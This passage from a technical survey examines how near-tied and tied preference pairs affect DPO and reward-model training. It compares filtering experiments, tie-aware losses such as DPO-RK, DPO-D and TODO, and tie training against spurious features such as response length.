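The full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO on all the pairs. On Arena-Hard, however, plain DPO did better with Llama, scoring 20.4% against 16.6% for the full method.

Pang and colleagues also ran a robustness test, which is more informative than their main comparison because it kept the amount of data in each stage the same. They moved the closest tenth of the pairs into the DPO stage and used the next-closest tenth for fine-tuning. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below plain DPO. This supports their claim that the closest pairs are better suited to imitation than to DPO, although the evidence comes from one run of each version.

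Pairs with a small but real gap seem to be different. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, 18,653 pairs went to fine-tuning and the win rate fell to 6.5%. The extra pairs may have been useful for DPO, or the longer fine-tuning stage may have undone some of DPO's effect.

The paper also includes two methods that discard difficult pairs, and neither improved the length-controlled win rate of Llama or Mistral over plain DPO. SelectiveDPO, which drops pairs that are hard for a model to learn, scored 8.9% with Llama and 3.9% with Mistral, compared with 9.4% and 5.1% for plain DPO, although it raised Llama's ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%. CHES, which filters pairs by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, scored 8.1% when it kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when it kept half. The plain DPO models came from a public repository, however,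 so differences in training may account for part of these gaps.

#### Selection by a small model's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a small model to pick the better response in each pair and estimate the gap between the two. They trained it on 30% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and had it label the remaining pairs. They then used DPO to train a larger model on either all the new labels or only the most confident ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a separate reward model preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before DPO. Each figure is the average of three results, for the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and the two combined.

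| Training pairs | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| All, small model's labels | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| All, human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |

The most confident 30% also gave the best result in each of the six individual comparisons. But the small models agreed with the human labels only about 65% of the time, so a model may be unsure either because the pair is a near-tie or because it cannot recognise a clear winner. Discarding the least confident labels removes both kinds of pair.

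The amount of training also differed. Every run made five passes over its data, so the model trained on 30% of the pairs received 30% as many updates. If five passes over the full dataset were too many, the shorter run had an advantage unrelated to near-ties. Training on a random 30% of the pairs would show how much of the gain came from shorter training.

Afzali and colleagues also tried down-weighting near-ties by multiplying each pair's loss by 2σ(d) − 1, where d is the small model's reward difference. The weight is 0.10 at d = 0.2 and 0.91 at d = 3, so near-ties stay in the data but have little influence. This beat keeping the top 30% or 40% of pairs in all six comparisons, and it doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

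The figures may not be comparable, though. On the combined data, the weighted Qwen model scored 75.2 and the filtered one 71.3. But the same Qwen model trained on human labels scored 61.8 in the paper's table of filtering results and 71.1 in the table that contains the weighted result. Because this baseline differs by 9 points between tables, the 3.9-point lead is hard to trust. The discrepancy is also a reason for caution about the gains from filtering, which come from single runs.

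#### A sweep of the minimum gap

Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating gap between paired responses in Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the model generates several responses per prompt, GPT-4o rates them along with one of its own, and a DPO update uses the pairs that meet the minimum gap. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had a length-controlled win rate of 31.7% against GPT-4o.

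| Minimum rating gap | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1 |

The win rates span only 2.4 points, although the largest dataset has 82 times as many pairs as the smallest, which would fill 57 batches at the training batch size of 32. The model seems to have needed only a small number of very clear pairs to learn nearly everything it could from this procedure, and adding closer pairs neither helped nor hurt much.

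Every setting in the sweep excluded ties, so it cannot show their effect. Tsai and colleagues note that the method's original developers found filtering better than training on all pairs, but did not include an unfiltered run in their own sweep. The number of updates also changed with the number of pairs, up to a limit of 2,000 per round, and GPT-4o judged both the training data and the final models. Discarding pairs shortened the training but did not reduce the number of ratings needed, because GPT-4o had to rate every response before filtering.

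OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, which relied on raters' own confidence instead of a model's scores, favoured keeping the uncertain pairs.

### What a fair test would hold constant

The filtering experiments differ in who judged the gap and in how much training each model received.

| Experiment | Judge of the gap | Equal numbers of pairs | Equal numbers of updates | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
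| *Secrets of RLHF*, ten groups | Ten reward models | Yes | Yes | Reward model |
| Pang and colleagues, 5,000-pair subsets | Language model's scores | Yes | Yes | Language model |
| Pang and colleagues, discarding the closest pairs | Language model's scores | No | No | Language model |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward model | Yes | Yes | Language model |
| Afzali and colleagues, filtering | Small model that also chose the winners | No | No | Language model |
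| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o with a rubric | No | No | Language model |

Some of the experiments compare equal numbers of close and clear pairs. Others discard pairs from a larger dataset, which also shortens the training. None of them uses human judgments of how much better one response is than the other, so they are weak evidence about a filter like Llama 3's.

A better experiment would train three models from one dataset: one on all of it, one after removing the close pairs, and one after removing the same number of pairs at random. If the second model beat the third but not the first, close pairs would be less valuable than average but still worth keeping. A fourth model, trained with new clear pairs in place of the close ones, would show what a developer gains by collecting more data.

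If both models are trained for the same number of updates, the one with the smaller dataset sees each pair more often and may memorise it. Researchers could report results both after one pass through the data and after an equal number of updates. They would also need to repeat each run, since many of the differences above are only a few points.

Researchers should measure the quality gap between two responses with repeated human votes, or at least with a model that was not trained on the labels being tested. To separate the effect of ties from that of labeling mistakes, they could remove mislabeled pairs that have a clear winner from every version of the dataset. They should also keep the mix of prompts the same across versions. Chen and colleagues came closer to this design by keeping the clear pairs fixed and adding tied pairs to DPO training.

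### Benchmarks with and without near-ties

A reward model trained without near-ties is most likely to lose accuracy on near-ties. Suppose two reward models both rank 95% of clear pairs correctly, but the one trained without near-ties ranks 50% of near-ties correctly and the one trained with them ranks 54%. A benchmark made up of clear pairs would give both models the same score, so it wouldn't show the loss from discarding near-ties.

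*Secrets of RLHF* divided its held-out pairs by preference strength and found that the differences between its training methods came mainly from the ambiguous and probably mislabelled pairs. A test set restricted to strong preferences would have hidden most of those differences.

Close pairs also become more common as the language model improves, as Meta found with Llama 2. A reward model used in reinforcement learning has to rank similar responses too. *Secrets of RLHF* reports that reward models distinguished less clearly between responses to the same prompt once reinforcement learning had changed the language model's outputs.

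Measuring accuracy on close pairs takes many labels, because even a perfect reward model will match only 55% of single labels if the better response wins 55% of votes. It would help to collect many votes on each test pair and compare the model's predicted win probability with the observed share of votes.

RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, includes a subset called Ties that does not need votes. Each prompt in Ties has several equally correct answers as well as incorrect ones. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers.

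The score combines two requirements. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.3, "blue" 2.0, "violet" 1.8 and the incorrect answer "brown" 0.5. The spread among the correct answers is 0.5 and the gap between "violet" and "brown" is 1.3, so the model meets both requirements. If "violet" scored only 0.9, the order would still be right, but the spread of 1.4 would exceed the gap of 0.4. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant would not change either result.

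Ties can therefore detect a reward model that gives very different scores to equally good answers, a problem that training only on decisive pairs could plausibly cause. It doesn't test whether a reward model can pick the slightly better of two good essays, because its answers are either correct or incorrect. Among the filtering experiments above, only *Secrets of RLHF* tested reward models, and it came out before RewardBench 2.

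## Can training on labelled ties match or beat discarding them?

The most direct test is to train one model on clear pairs and another on the same pairs plus ties, as Chen and colleagues did for translation and summarisation. With ordinary DPO, adding ties tended to lower the best score the model could reach. With a loss that gives ties their own probability, the model trained with ties usually did about as well as one trained without them, while staying closer to the reference model.

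### Adding ties to ordinary DPO

The translation experiments used a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model and covered Chinese to English and French to English. They selected clear and tied pairs by the gap between the two translations' scores on BLEURT, an automatic metric trained to rate translations. Each sentence supplied one pair of each kind, so adding the ties doubled the number of training pairs without changing the clear ones. Ordinary DPO needs a winner, so the higher-scoring translation in each tied pair was labelled the winner, however small its lead.

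Chen and colleagues tested whether the winner labels in tied pairs carried any information by swapping winner and loser in every tied pair of Reddit post summaries. The model's summaries beat human-written ones 58.6% of the time when it was trained on the original labels and 60.9% when it was trained on the swapped ones. With 256 summaries, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the swap made no detectable difference.

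On Chinese-to-English translation, the starting model scored 61.6 on BLEURT. DPO on clear pairs raised the score to 67.1 at the better settings of β. Adding ties lowered the best score to 66.6, a loss of half a point from a gain of 5.5. On French-to-English translation, the best scores were 76.5 without ties and 76.4 with them. For summaries, the best win rates were 71.5% without ties and 69.5% with them, a gap smaller than the standard error.

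The change in KL divergence was much larger. At β = 0.5 on Chinese to English, adding ties reduced it from 51.0 to 15.5, while BLEURT hardly changed (66.5 and 66.4). At β = 0.1, the ties may have prevented a failure. The model trained only on clear pairs had a KL divergence of 174 and the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the references, and COMET, a second translation metric, rated them below the starting model's. With ties, the translations were 16% longer than the references.

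Chen and colleagues explain the lower KL divergence with a result about the ideal DPO model. If the first response truly wins with probability p, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by

[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

At β = 0.5, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds by 81 for a pair with p = 0.9. For a tie, p = 0.5 and the odds stay the same. The model can't learn that p is 0.5 from a single tied pair with a recorded winner, but it can from many similar pairs with arbitrary winners, because their labels conflict.

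The training curves are consistent with this explanation. Reward differences barely grew on tied pairs, and on clear pairs they grew much less than in training without ties. The gradient weights also stayed high.

### DPO-RK and DPO-D

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry rule in DPO with the Rao–Kupper model (DPO-RK) and the Davidson model (DPO-D). For DPO-RK, the loss terms −log P(win) and −log P(tie) become

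−log σ(d − α) for a clear pair, and

−log[(ν_RK² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α)] for a tie.

For DPO-D, they are

log[1 + exp(−d) + 2ν_D exp(−d/2)] for a clear pair, and

the same expression plus d/2 − log(2ν_D) for a tie.

Both tie terms are lowest at d = 0 and rise equally on either side, so training on a tie shrinks the gap between the two responses, whichever one the model favours. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to d, before multiplying by β, at ν_RK = 3 and ν_D = 1.

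| Reward difference | Ordinary DPO, winner | DPO-RK, winner | DPO-RK, tie | DPO-D, winner | DPO-D, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | up 0.50 | up 0.75 | 0 | up 0.50 | 0 |
| d = 1 | up 0.27 | up 0.52 | down 0.37 | up 0.38 | down 0.12 |
| d = 3 | up 0.05 | up 0.13 | down 0.85 | up 0.18 | down 0.32 |

Both new losses push harder than ordinary DPO on clear pairs once the winner leads, which matters for the results below.

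A soft label of 0.5 would have a similar effect. It pulls d down with strength 0.23 at d = 1 and 0.45 at d = 3, which falls between the strengths of the two tie losses. Chen and colleagues mainly compared their approach with forcing a winner and with discarding ties, so their main comparisons don't show whether a tie model is needed or whether any loss that pulls the scores of tied responses together would work as well.

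### Performance at a given KL divergence

Both new losses recovered the half point in Chinese-to-English translation. DPO-RK reached a BLEURT score of 67.1 at a KL divergence of 11.7 and DPO-D reached it at 13.3, while ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs reached it at 29.0.

The summaries show a similar advantage. PairRM, a small model that compares responses, judged each summary against a human-written one. Chen and colleagues compared PairRM with GPT-4 as judges of eight systems and found that the two gave close win rates. The table gives win rates in per cent, with KL divergence in brackets.

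| KL divergence | Ordinary DPO, clear pairs | Ordinary DPO, with ties | DPO-RK, with ties | DPO-D, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 | 57.8 (3.8) | 58.6 (4.5) | 61.7 (4.3) | — |
| About 6 to 8 | 59.0 (5.8) | 57.8 (7.6) | 65.6 (6.2) | 64.8 (6.8) |
| About 10 to 12 | 63.7 (10.0) | — | 68.0 (12.5) | 67.2 (9.9) |
| Best at any KL | 71.5 (57.1) | 69.5 (70.7) | 68.0 (12.5) | 71.5 (54.1) |

None of these gaps is much larger than the sampling error, but the new losses do better in every row where the KL divergence is low. If a developer wants the highest win rate and doesn't mind a large KL divergence, discarding the ties works just as well.

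Training on ties doesn't always keep the model closer to the reference at the same β. In the summary experiment at β = 0.3, the KL divergence was 10.0 for ordinary DPO on clear pairs, 12.5 for DPO-RK and 22.5 for DPO-D. The stronger push on clear pairs probably outweighed the restraint from the ties. A developer who switches to one of these losses should retune β.

The French results are less favourable, because modelling the ties did no better than using ordinary DPO and assigning their winners arbitrarily. BLEURT scores were about the same for all four methods, but BLEURT had also been used to choose the training pairs. At β from 0.5 to 1.2, DPO-RK's translations were 20% to 57% longer than the references and scored 24 to 31 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, while ordinary DPO on clear pairs scored 37 to 39. Ordinary DPO with the ties included and arbitrary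 winners had the lowest KL divergence, 6.3, and a BLEU score of 39.0.

Every run used the same random seed. Testing many values of β partly makes up for the lack of repeats, but some runs look erratic. DPO-D's KL divergence on French-to-English translation jumped from 19.9 at β = 0.3 to 51.9 at β = 0.5, then fell to 12.8 at β = 0.7.

### Why a model that never saw ties is confident about them

Chen and colleagues also built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs from Chinese sentences that the models had not trained on. They used each model's reward differences to classify the pairs as clear or tied, once with the Rao–Kupper probabilities and once with Davidson's. The table shows the results at β = 0.1. Reward differences are means with standard deviations, and accuracies are percentages.

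| Training | d on clear pairs | d on tied pairs | Accuracy, Rao–Kupper rule | Accuracy, Davidson rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 60.1 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary DPO, with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 73.1 | — |
| DPO-D, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | — | 73.8 |

The model trained only on clear pairs has an average difference close to zero on ties, so it doesn't systematically favour the better-scored translation. But its individual differences are very large, and most of its win probabilities on tied pairs are close to 0 or 1. For example, a difference of d = 13 implies a win probability of 99.9998%.

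The plain loss keeps falling as d grows, so training on clear pairs alone never favours a small d. The model learns to turn differences in wording into large differences in log-probability, and it does the same for two equally good translations, because they also differ in wording. DPO sums these differences over all the tokens, so the total can easily reach 10 or more in either direction.

Confident predictions raise the average loss on ties with arbitrary winners. Suppose two similar tied pairs have opposite labels. If the model gives both a difference of d = 3 in the same direction, the loss is 0.05 on one and 3.05 on the other, an average of 1.55. At d = 0 the average is 0.69. This is why even ordinary DPO became less confident when trained on ties, and why a loss with an explicit target for ties did better still.

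DPO-RK was more accurate overall than ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, but less accurate on the clear pairs themselves. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, ordinary DPO correctly classified 87.1% of the clear pairs and 33.1% of the ties, while DPO-RK correctly classified 74.5% and 71.7%. DPO-RK presumably misclassified some of the clear pairs as ties.

The comparison at β = 0.1 also overstates the advantage of the new losses, because the ordinary DPO model at that setting produced translations three times too long. At β = 0.5, the new losses still led by 11 points under the Rao–Kupper rule (64.2% against 52.8%) and by 9 under Davidson's. A cut-off tuned to each model would be fairer than a fixed one, since ordinary DPO spreads all its reward differences more widely. Tuning would help little at β = 0.1, where the tied pairs are as spread out as the clear ones, but it might help at β = 0.5.

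### Ties in better translations and correct solutions

In their slides, Chen and colleagues describe two experiments, added in the conference version, that use other definitions of a tie. For translation pairs from the ALMA-R preference dataset, they counted a pair as a tie when quality metrics ranked the two translations in opposite orders. These pairs resemble the trade-offs that a human rater might call a tie. DPO-RK and DPO-D, each at its best β, beat ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs on all the metrics.

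The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of the test problems before preference training. When all eight of the model's sampled solutions to a problem were correct, Chen and colleagues randomly chose two as a tied pair. The new losses gave higher accuracy than ordinary DPO, and the researchers attribute the gain to preserving correct answers.

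These ties are more reliable than ties inferred from a small score gap, because both final answers are known to be correct. They also come from problems that a clear-pair dataset leaves out, because when every sample is correct, none can serve as the loser. Discarding the ties therefore removes these problems from training, and training only on the rest can make the model fail problems it used to solve. Other ways of preserving performance on easy problems, such as fine-tuning on one of the correct solutions, might help as much.

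### TODO

*TODO* uses the same loss as DPO-RK under a different name, but sets the threshold α to 0.5 instead of 1.10. At 0.5, two equal responses have a 24% chance of tying, which is about how often Hasegawa and colleagues' American tasters chose "no preference" for identical juices. In the paper's experiments, results changed little for α between 0.1 and 0.8.

They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and varied the share of ties, defined as pairs with identical GPT-4 scores, from 0% to 30%. Ties replaced decisive pairs, 6,000 of them at the 30% level, whereas Chen and colleagues added ties without removing any pairs. They also trained the models with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, treating one response in each tie as the winner.

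The table lists results for ordinary DPO first and TODO second. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 scored out of 10. The other columns show the average percentage score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Share of ties | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama, MT-Bench | Mistral, six tests | Llama, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 / 6.74 | 6.69 / 6.74 | 66.2 / 71.0 | 70.8 / 71.0 |
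| 10% | 6.35 / 6.62 | 6.52 / 6.67 | 70.6 / 71.1 | 70.7 / 70.9 |
| 20% | 6.20 / 6.41 | 6.73 / 6.91 | 70.8 / 71.2 | 70.4 / 71.0 |
| 30% | 6.14 / 6.24 | 6.71 / 6.69 | 65.6 / 67.4 | 70.5 / 71.1 |

TODO beats ordinary DPO in almost every comparison, but the ties can't be the main reason. With Mistral, its largest leads on both measures came from data without any ties. TODO is then just DPO with a constant margin of 0.5, so the margin or chance must explain the difference. Comparing TODO's own scores across mixtures is a better test of ties. Mistral's MT-Bench score falls steadily from 6.74 to 6.24 as ties replace decisive pairs, while Llama's rises at 20% ties and then drops back. On the six tests, the best mixture beats the tie-free version by no more than 0.2 points.

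A second set of Mistral runs in the paper had the opposite result, with TODO's MT-Bench score on UltraFeedback rising from 5.85 without ties to 5.96 with 20% ties. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the ties are better or worse than the decisive pairs they replaced. Matching the tie-free model would still be useful to a developer who would otherwise discard the ties, because the tie-free model was trained on up to 6,000 more decisive pairs.

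The same set of runs includes the only experiment of this kind that used ties from human voters. The researchers trained Mistral on Chatbot Arena conversations, either without ties or with 17% of them, and measured how often the model ranked the winner first in test pairs that voters had not tied.

| Method | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with 17% ties | MT-Bench without ties | MT-Bench with 17% ties |
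|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.5 | 76.3 | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| TODO | 76.8 | 78.5 | 5.52 | 5.83 |

TODO with ties had the best result on both measures. Its accuracy was 1 point higher than that of ordinary DPO without ties, the comparison a developer would care about. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 1,500 pairs, so the lead is about 15 pairs, or roughly one standard error. The comparison is fair because at α = 0.5 the model never rates a tie as the most likely outcome, so the accuracy of both methods depends only on which response has the higher reward.

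### Letting model raters decline to choose

*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) applies the idea to language models that label training data. It lets a model "stay silent" when it cannot reliably distinguish two responses, whereas the usual prompt makes it pick a winner. Silence counts as a tie, and the training loss models ties. The researchers found that training on labels from small models with this option produced better-aligned models than training on forced choices from larger models or human experts. They conclude that respecting a rater's limits matters more than using a more capable rater.

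If a small rater can declare ties, it could be almost as accurate on the pairs where it names a winner as a large rater that must always choose. Take again the 1,000 pairs of which 400 have a true gap of 0.2 and 600 a gap of 3. A large rater that follows the Bradley–Terry rule and must choose gets 21% of them wrong. A small rater that detects only half of each gap gets 30% wrong when it must choose. If it can declare ties as in the Rao–Kupper model with α = 1.10, it names a winner in about 600 pairs and gets 22% of those wrong.

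But the tie option would help the large rater too. In this example, its error rate would fall to 13%, and it would still name a winner in about 730 pairs. Comparing small raters with ties to large raters without them changes both the rater's size and the tie option, so a researcher has to test both sizes with and without the option to find out which matters more.

The method also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". None of the losses above can use that distinction, because they depend only on d. A loss that treats the categories separately could encourage both answers when both are correct and discourage both when both are broken. Chatbot Arena votes already include a "both are bad" label, so a developer who has them can identify the second category without further annotation.

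### What made each pair a tie

The experiments differ most in where their ties came from.

| Experiment | What made a pair a tie |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | Closest BLEURT scores |
| Chen and colleagues, summaries | Smallest reward difference from a DPO model |
| Chen and colleagues, ALMA-R | Metrics disagreed on the order |
| Chen and colleagues, GSM8K | All sampled solutions were correct |
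| Liu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | A language model judged the responses equally good |
| *TODO*, UltraFeedback | Identical GPT-4 scores |
| *TODO*, Chatbot Arena | People voted for a tie |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | A model rater declined to choose |

WebGPT's comparisons had an "Equally good" option, and Chatbot Arena began collecting tie votes in 2023. But Liu and colleagues simulated ties because they thought earlier preference datasets had none, and Chen and colleagues also say no substantial dataset with human tie labels was available.

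Ties from a scorer are more uniform than ties from people. Every tied translation pair has a small BLEURT gap, so the same pull towards d = 0 suits them all, at least by BLEURT's standard. The 73% classification accuracy also measures how well a model predicts BLEURT's ties, not human ones. People also choose a tie because they see a trade-off, can't judge the answers or want to move on. If the true difference is 3 but the rater couldn't judge, DPO-RK pulls the rewards together with a weight of 0.85, nearly twice that of a soft label. DPO-D's weaker pull of 0.32 might therefore work better for ties from careless raters, although nobody has compared the two losses on human ties.

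The evidence also comes almost entirely from DPO, where training on a tie directly keeps the language model's odds between the two responses close to the reference model's. A separate reward model has no reference model, so it can only learn from a tie which differences between responses shouldn't affect the score. *TODO* leaves that use of its loss to future work.

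## Can ties stop a model from learning irrelevant features?

A tie can teach a model which differences between responses to ignore. If a short answer and a long one are equally good, length should not affect the score. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called tie training. It targets spurious features, such as length or agreement with the user's opinions, which correlate with quality in the training pairs but don't contribute to it. The method adds tied pairs whose responses differ in these features and picks the winner of each pair at random.

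### How correct labels teach the wrong feature

Suppose a model can tell from the text which of two responses is more accurate, but gets this right in only 80% of pairs. Suppose also that the more accurate response is the longer one in 60% of pairs, whether or not the model has read the accuracy correctly. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, found that about 60% of the winners were longer in a mixture of 700,000 preference pairs. Every label in this example is correct, so the more accurate response always wins. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward difference is

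d = 1.39 × accuracy + 0.41 × length,

where "accuracy" is +1 if the model reads the first response as more accurate and −1 otherwise, and "length" is +1 if the first response is longer and −1 otherwise. The two weights are ln(0.8/0.2) and ln(0.6/0.4). Extra data of the same kind makes these estimates more precise, but the length weight stays at 0.41. When two responses are equally accurate, the longer one leads by 0.41. At β = 0.1, this means that DPO has multiplied its odds by about 58.

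The model gives length a weight here because, on the training data, length helps predict which answer is preferred when the model misjudges accuracy. This fails if the relationship between length and preference changes, for instance because a language model has learned to pad its answers.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They assume that training changes the weights only a little, so that a simple quadratic curve approximates the loss. The best weights θ, measured as changes from the reference model, then satisfy

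Σθ = (2/β)μ,

where μ is the average feature difference between winner and loser, and Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences. Solving for the spurious features shows two ways in which they gain weight. If winners are longer on average, the very first training step already raises the weight on length. And if the length gap varies with the quality gap, some of the weight that belongs to quality leaks into length.

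Spurious weights are only "generically" nonzero in the theorem, because the two effects can cancel. They cancel completely if raters follow the Bradley–Terry rule and the model can measure exactly the features they respond to. The loss is then lowest at the true weights, which include a weight of zero for length. In a simulation with raters of this kind, the spurious weights overshot early in training and then gradually fell. The theorem therefore matters most for models that can't fully measure the features raters respond to, which surely include language models.

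A spurious weight does no harm while the correlation lasts. When the correlation changes, adding more training pairs with the old correlation shrinks only part of the resulting error, and the rest remains however many the developer adds.

### What a randomly labelled tie does

If a tie enters training once with each response as the winner, its total loss is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d).

This loss is lowest at d = 0, as it is for arbitrarily chosen winners in ordinary DPO, because a label that contradicts the model's preference produces a larger gradient than one that matches it. At d = 1, the matching label pushes d up with a gradient of size 0.27, and the opposite label pushes it down with one of size 0.73.

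When a long and a short response are tied and the model scores them as equally accurate, changing the accuracy weight doesn't affect d, so training can lower the loss only by shrinking the length weight. Giving each tie one random label has the same effect on average over many ties, and the developer can leave the DPO code unchanged. The two-way loss is twice the soft-label loss with a target of 0.5, so only the choice of pairs is new.

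How much the weights shrink depends on the share of decisive pairs, p, and on how strongly the ties differ in the spurious features. Let r be the variance of those differences in the ties divided by their variance in the decisive pairs. In the simplest case, where all the spurious features vary equally and independently, the fraction of the spurious weight that survives is at most

p/(p + (1 − p)r).

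With 75% decisive pairs, the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375 when r = 5 and 0.75 when r = 1, so ties with a large contrast are much more effective. In the length example, minimising the full loss with 25% ties and r = 5 reduces the length weight from 0.41 to 0.11, or 28% of its original value. The accuracy weight barely changes, from 1.39 to 1.38.

The proof assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, that reward differences stay well below 1, and that tied responses match exactly in the features that matter. It also assumes a stability condition, which is that adding the ties does not increase the influence of the decisive pairs on the spurious weights. This condition always holds for a spurious feature whose differences are uncorrelated with differences in quality, but a badly chosen set of ties could violate it when several features interact.

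Exact equality in the features that matter seems less important in practice. In one simulation, the two items in each tie differed slightly in those features (variance 0.1) and strongly in the spurious ones (variance 5). The spurious weights still fell sharply, and the other weights moved closer to those of a model trained without spurious features.

### Tests with a neural network and with hotels

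Moya and colleagues next tried a small neural network, for which the linear theory doesn't strictly hold. They gave each item a hidden quality value, generated relevant and spurious features from it, and scrambled both with a second, fixed network. When they reversed the spurious correlations at test time, a model trained only on decisive pairs chose correctly about 25% of the time, well below chance. Increasing the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. With 25% ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only with the larger training sets.

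Ties reduced the network's reliance on spurious features but did not remove it. Without ties, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they opposed it. With ties, the gap was about 45 points.

For their language-model experiment, the researchers built a synthetic task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct compares two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determine which hotel is better. Seven other details, such as the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, are irrelevant but correlate almost perfectly with quality in the training data. They trained the model with DPO on 5,000 decisive pairs, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the total.

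In the high-contrast ties, one hotel got the best values for all seven details and the other got the worst. In the low-contrast ties, which served as a control, the details followed quality as usual, so two equally good hotels also had similar details. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Correlation unchanged | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
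| With low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The control matters because both sets of ties also lengthened the training. With reversed correlations, the low-contrast ties accounted for 12.7 of the 22.5 points gained, and the higher contrast added the other 9.8. With the correlation removed, the contrast made almost no difference.

A weak reliance on the seven details would explain why the model with high-contrast ties did better on reversed correlations than on removed ones. If worse hotels always have better-looking details, a small weight on those details narrows every gap but rarely changes the order. With the correlations removed, the details are random and can decide a close comparison in favor of either hotel.

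When ties made up 10% of the training data, accuracy on reversed correlations rose by 11.4 points. That was about half the 22.3-point gain when ties made up 50%.

### Which ties help most

*Selective Tie Learning*, which shares three authors with the first paper, examines which ties a developer should add when it can add only a few. The two-way loss has zero slope at d = 0, so a tie that the model already scores as equal has no effect on training. The slope grows with the size of d and levels off when d is large.

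The developer therefore trains a model on the decisive pairs alone, uses it to score a pool of ties, and keeps the ties with the largest reward differences in either direction. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the decisive pairs and the selected ties. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed feature differences, the researchers prove that no other rule for choosing ties based only on the reward differences does better on average, at least when there is only a small amount of tie training.

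They tested the rule on a harder version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, each decisive pair had one safe and one unsafe response, and the safe one always won. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamonds into each response, usually more into the safe one. Each tie paired a safe response with its diamonds and the same response without them. Each experiment had 5,000 decisive pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the correlations reverse.

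| Ties added | Llama 1B, hotels | Llama 1B, emojis | Qwen 4B, hotels | Qwen 4B, emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6 | 59.3 | 27.2 | 63.4 |
| 500 with the largest reward differences | 92.1 | 68.4 | 62.6 | 71.1 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3 | 75.5 | About 82 | About 80 |

Without ties, the hotel accuracy was 30.5% for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen. For Llama, 300 selected ties on hotels and 500 on emojis did better than 750 random ones. The Llama results are averages over three runs, but the Qwen results come from a single run and are less certain. A more compute-intensive selection method, which estimates each tie's effect from the model's gradients, did about as well overall.

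High accuracy on reversed correlations could also mean that the model has learned to prefer fewer diamonds. The researchers tested this by making the spurious features independent of quality, so a preference in either direction would only add noise. The 500 selected ties still outperformed 500 random ones, 92.9% to 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% to 77.5% on emojis.

Adding ties after a model has finished preference training seems to work less well than including them from a fresh start. Llama reached 80.2% accuracy on reversed correlations when the trained hotel model was trained further with all 2,000 ties, compared with 95.3% from a fresh start. The average squared reward difference on held-out ties was 27.4 before any tie training, 0.5 after the fresh start and 32.8 after continued training. Continued training made the model more accurate but no less sensitive to the irrelevant details.

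### Where equal pairs could come from

In these experiments the researchers knew which features were irrelevant, so they could change only those features. This is rarely possible with real preference data. Making an answer longer usually adds a caveat or an example, and someone has to decide whether the addition improved the answer.

If the developer suspects a particular feature, a language model can create a tie by rewriting a response to change that feature, and a rater can check that the quality is the same. Ordinary annotation also produces ties, and the responses in them may differ in many features that nobody has thought to list. But some of those ties come from raters who couldn't judge the responses. If one response is actually much better, a random label reduces the weights on the features that make it better.

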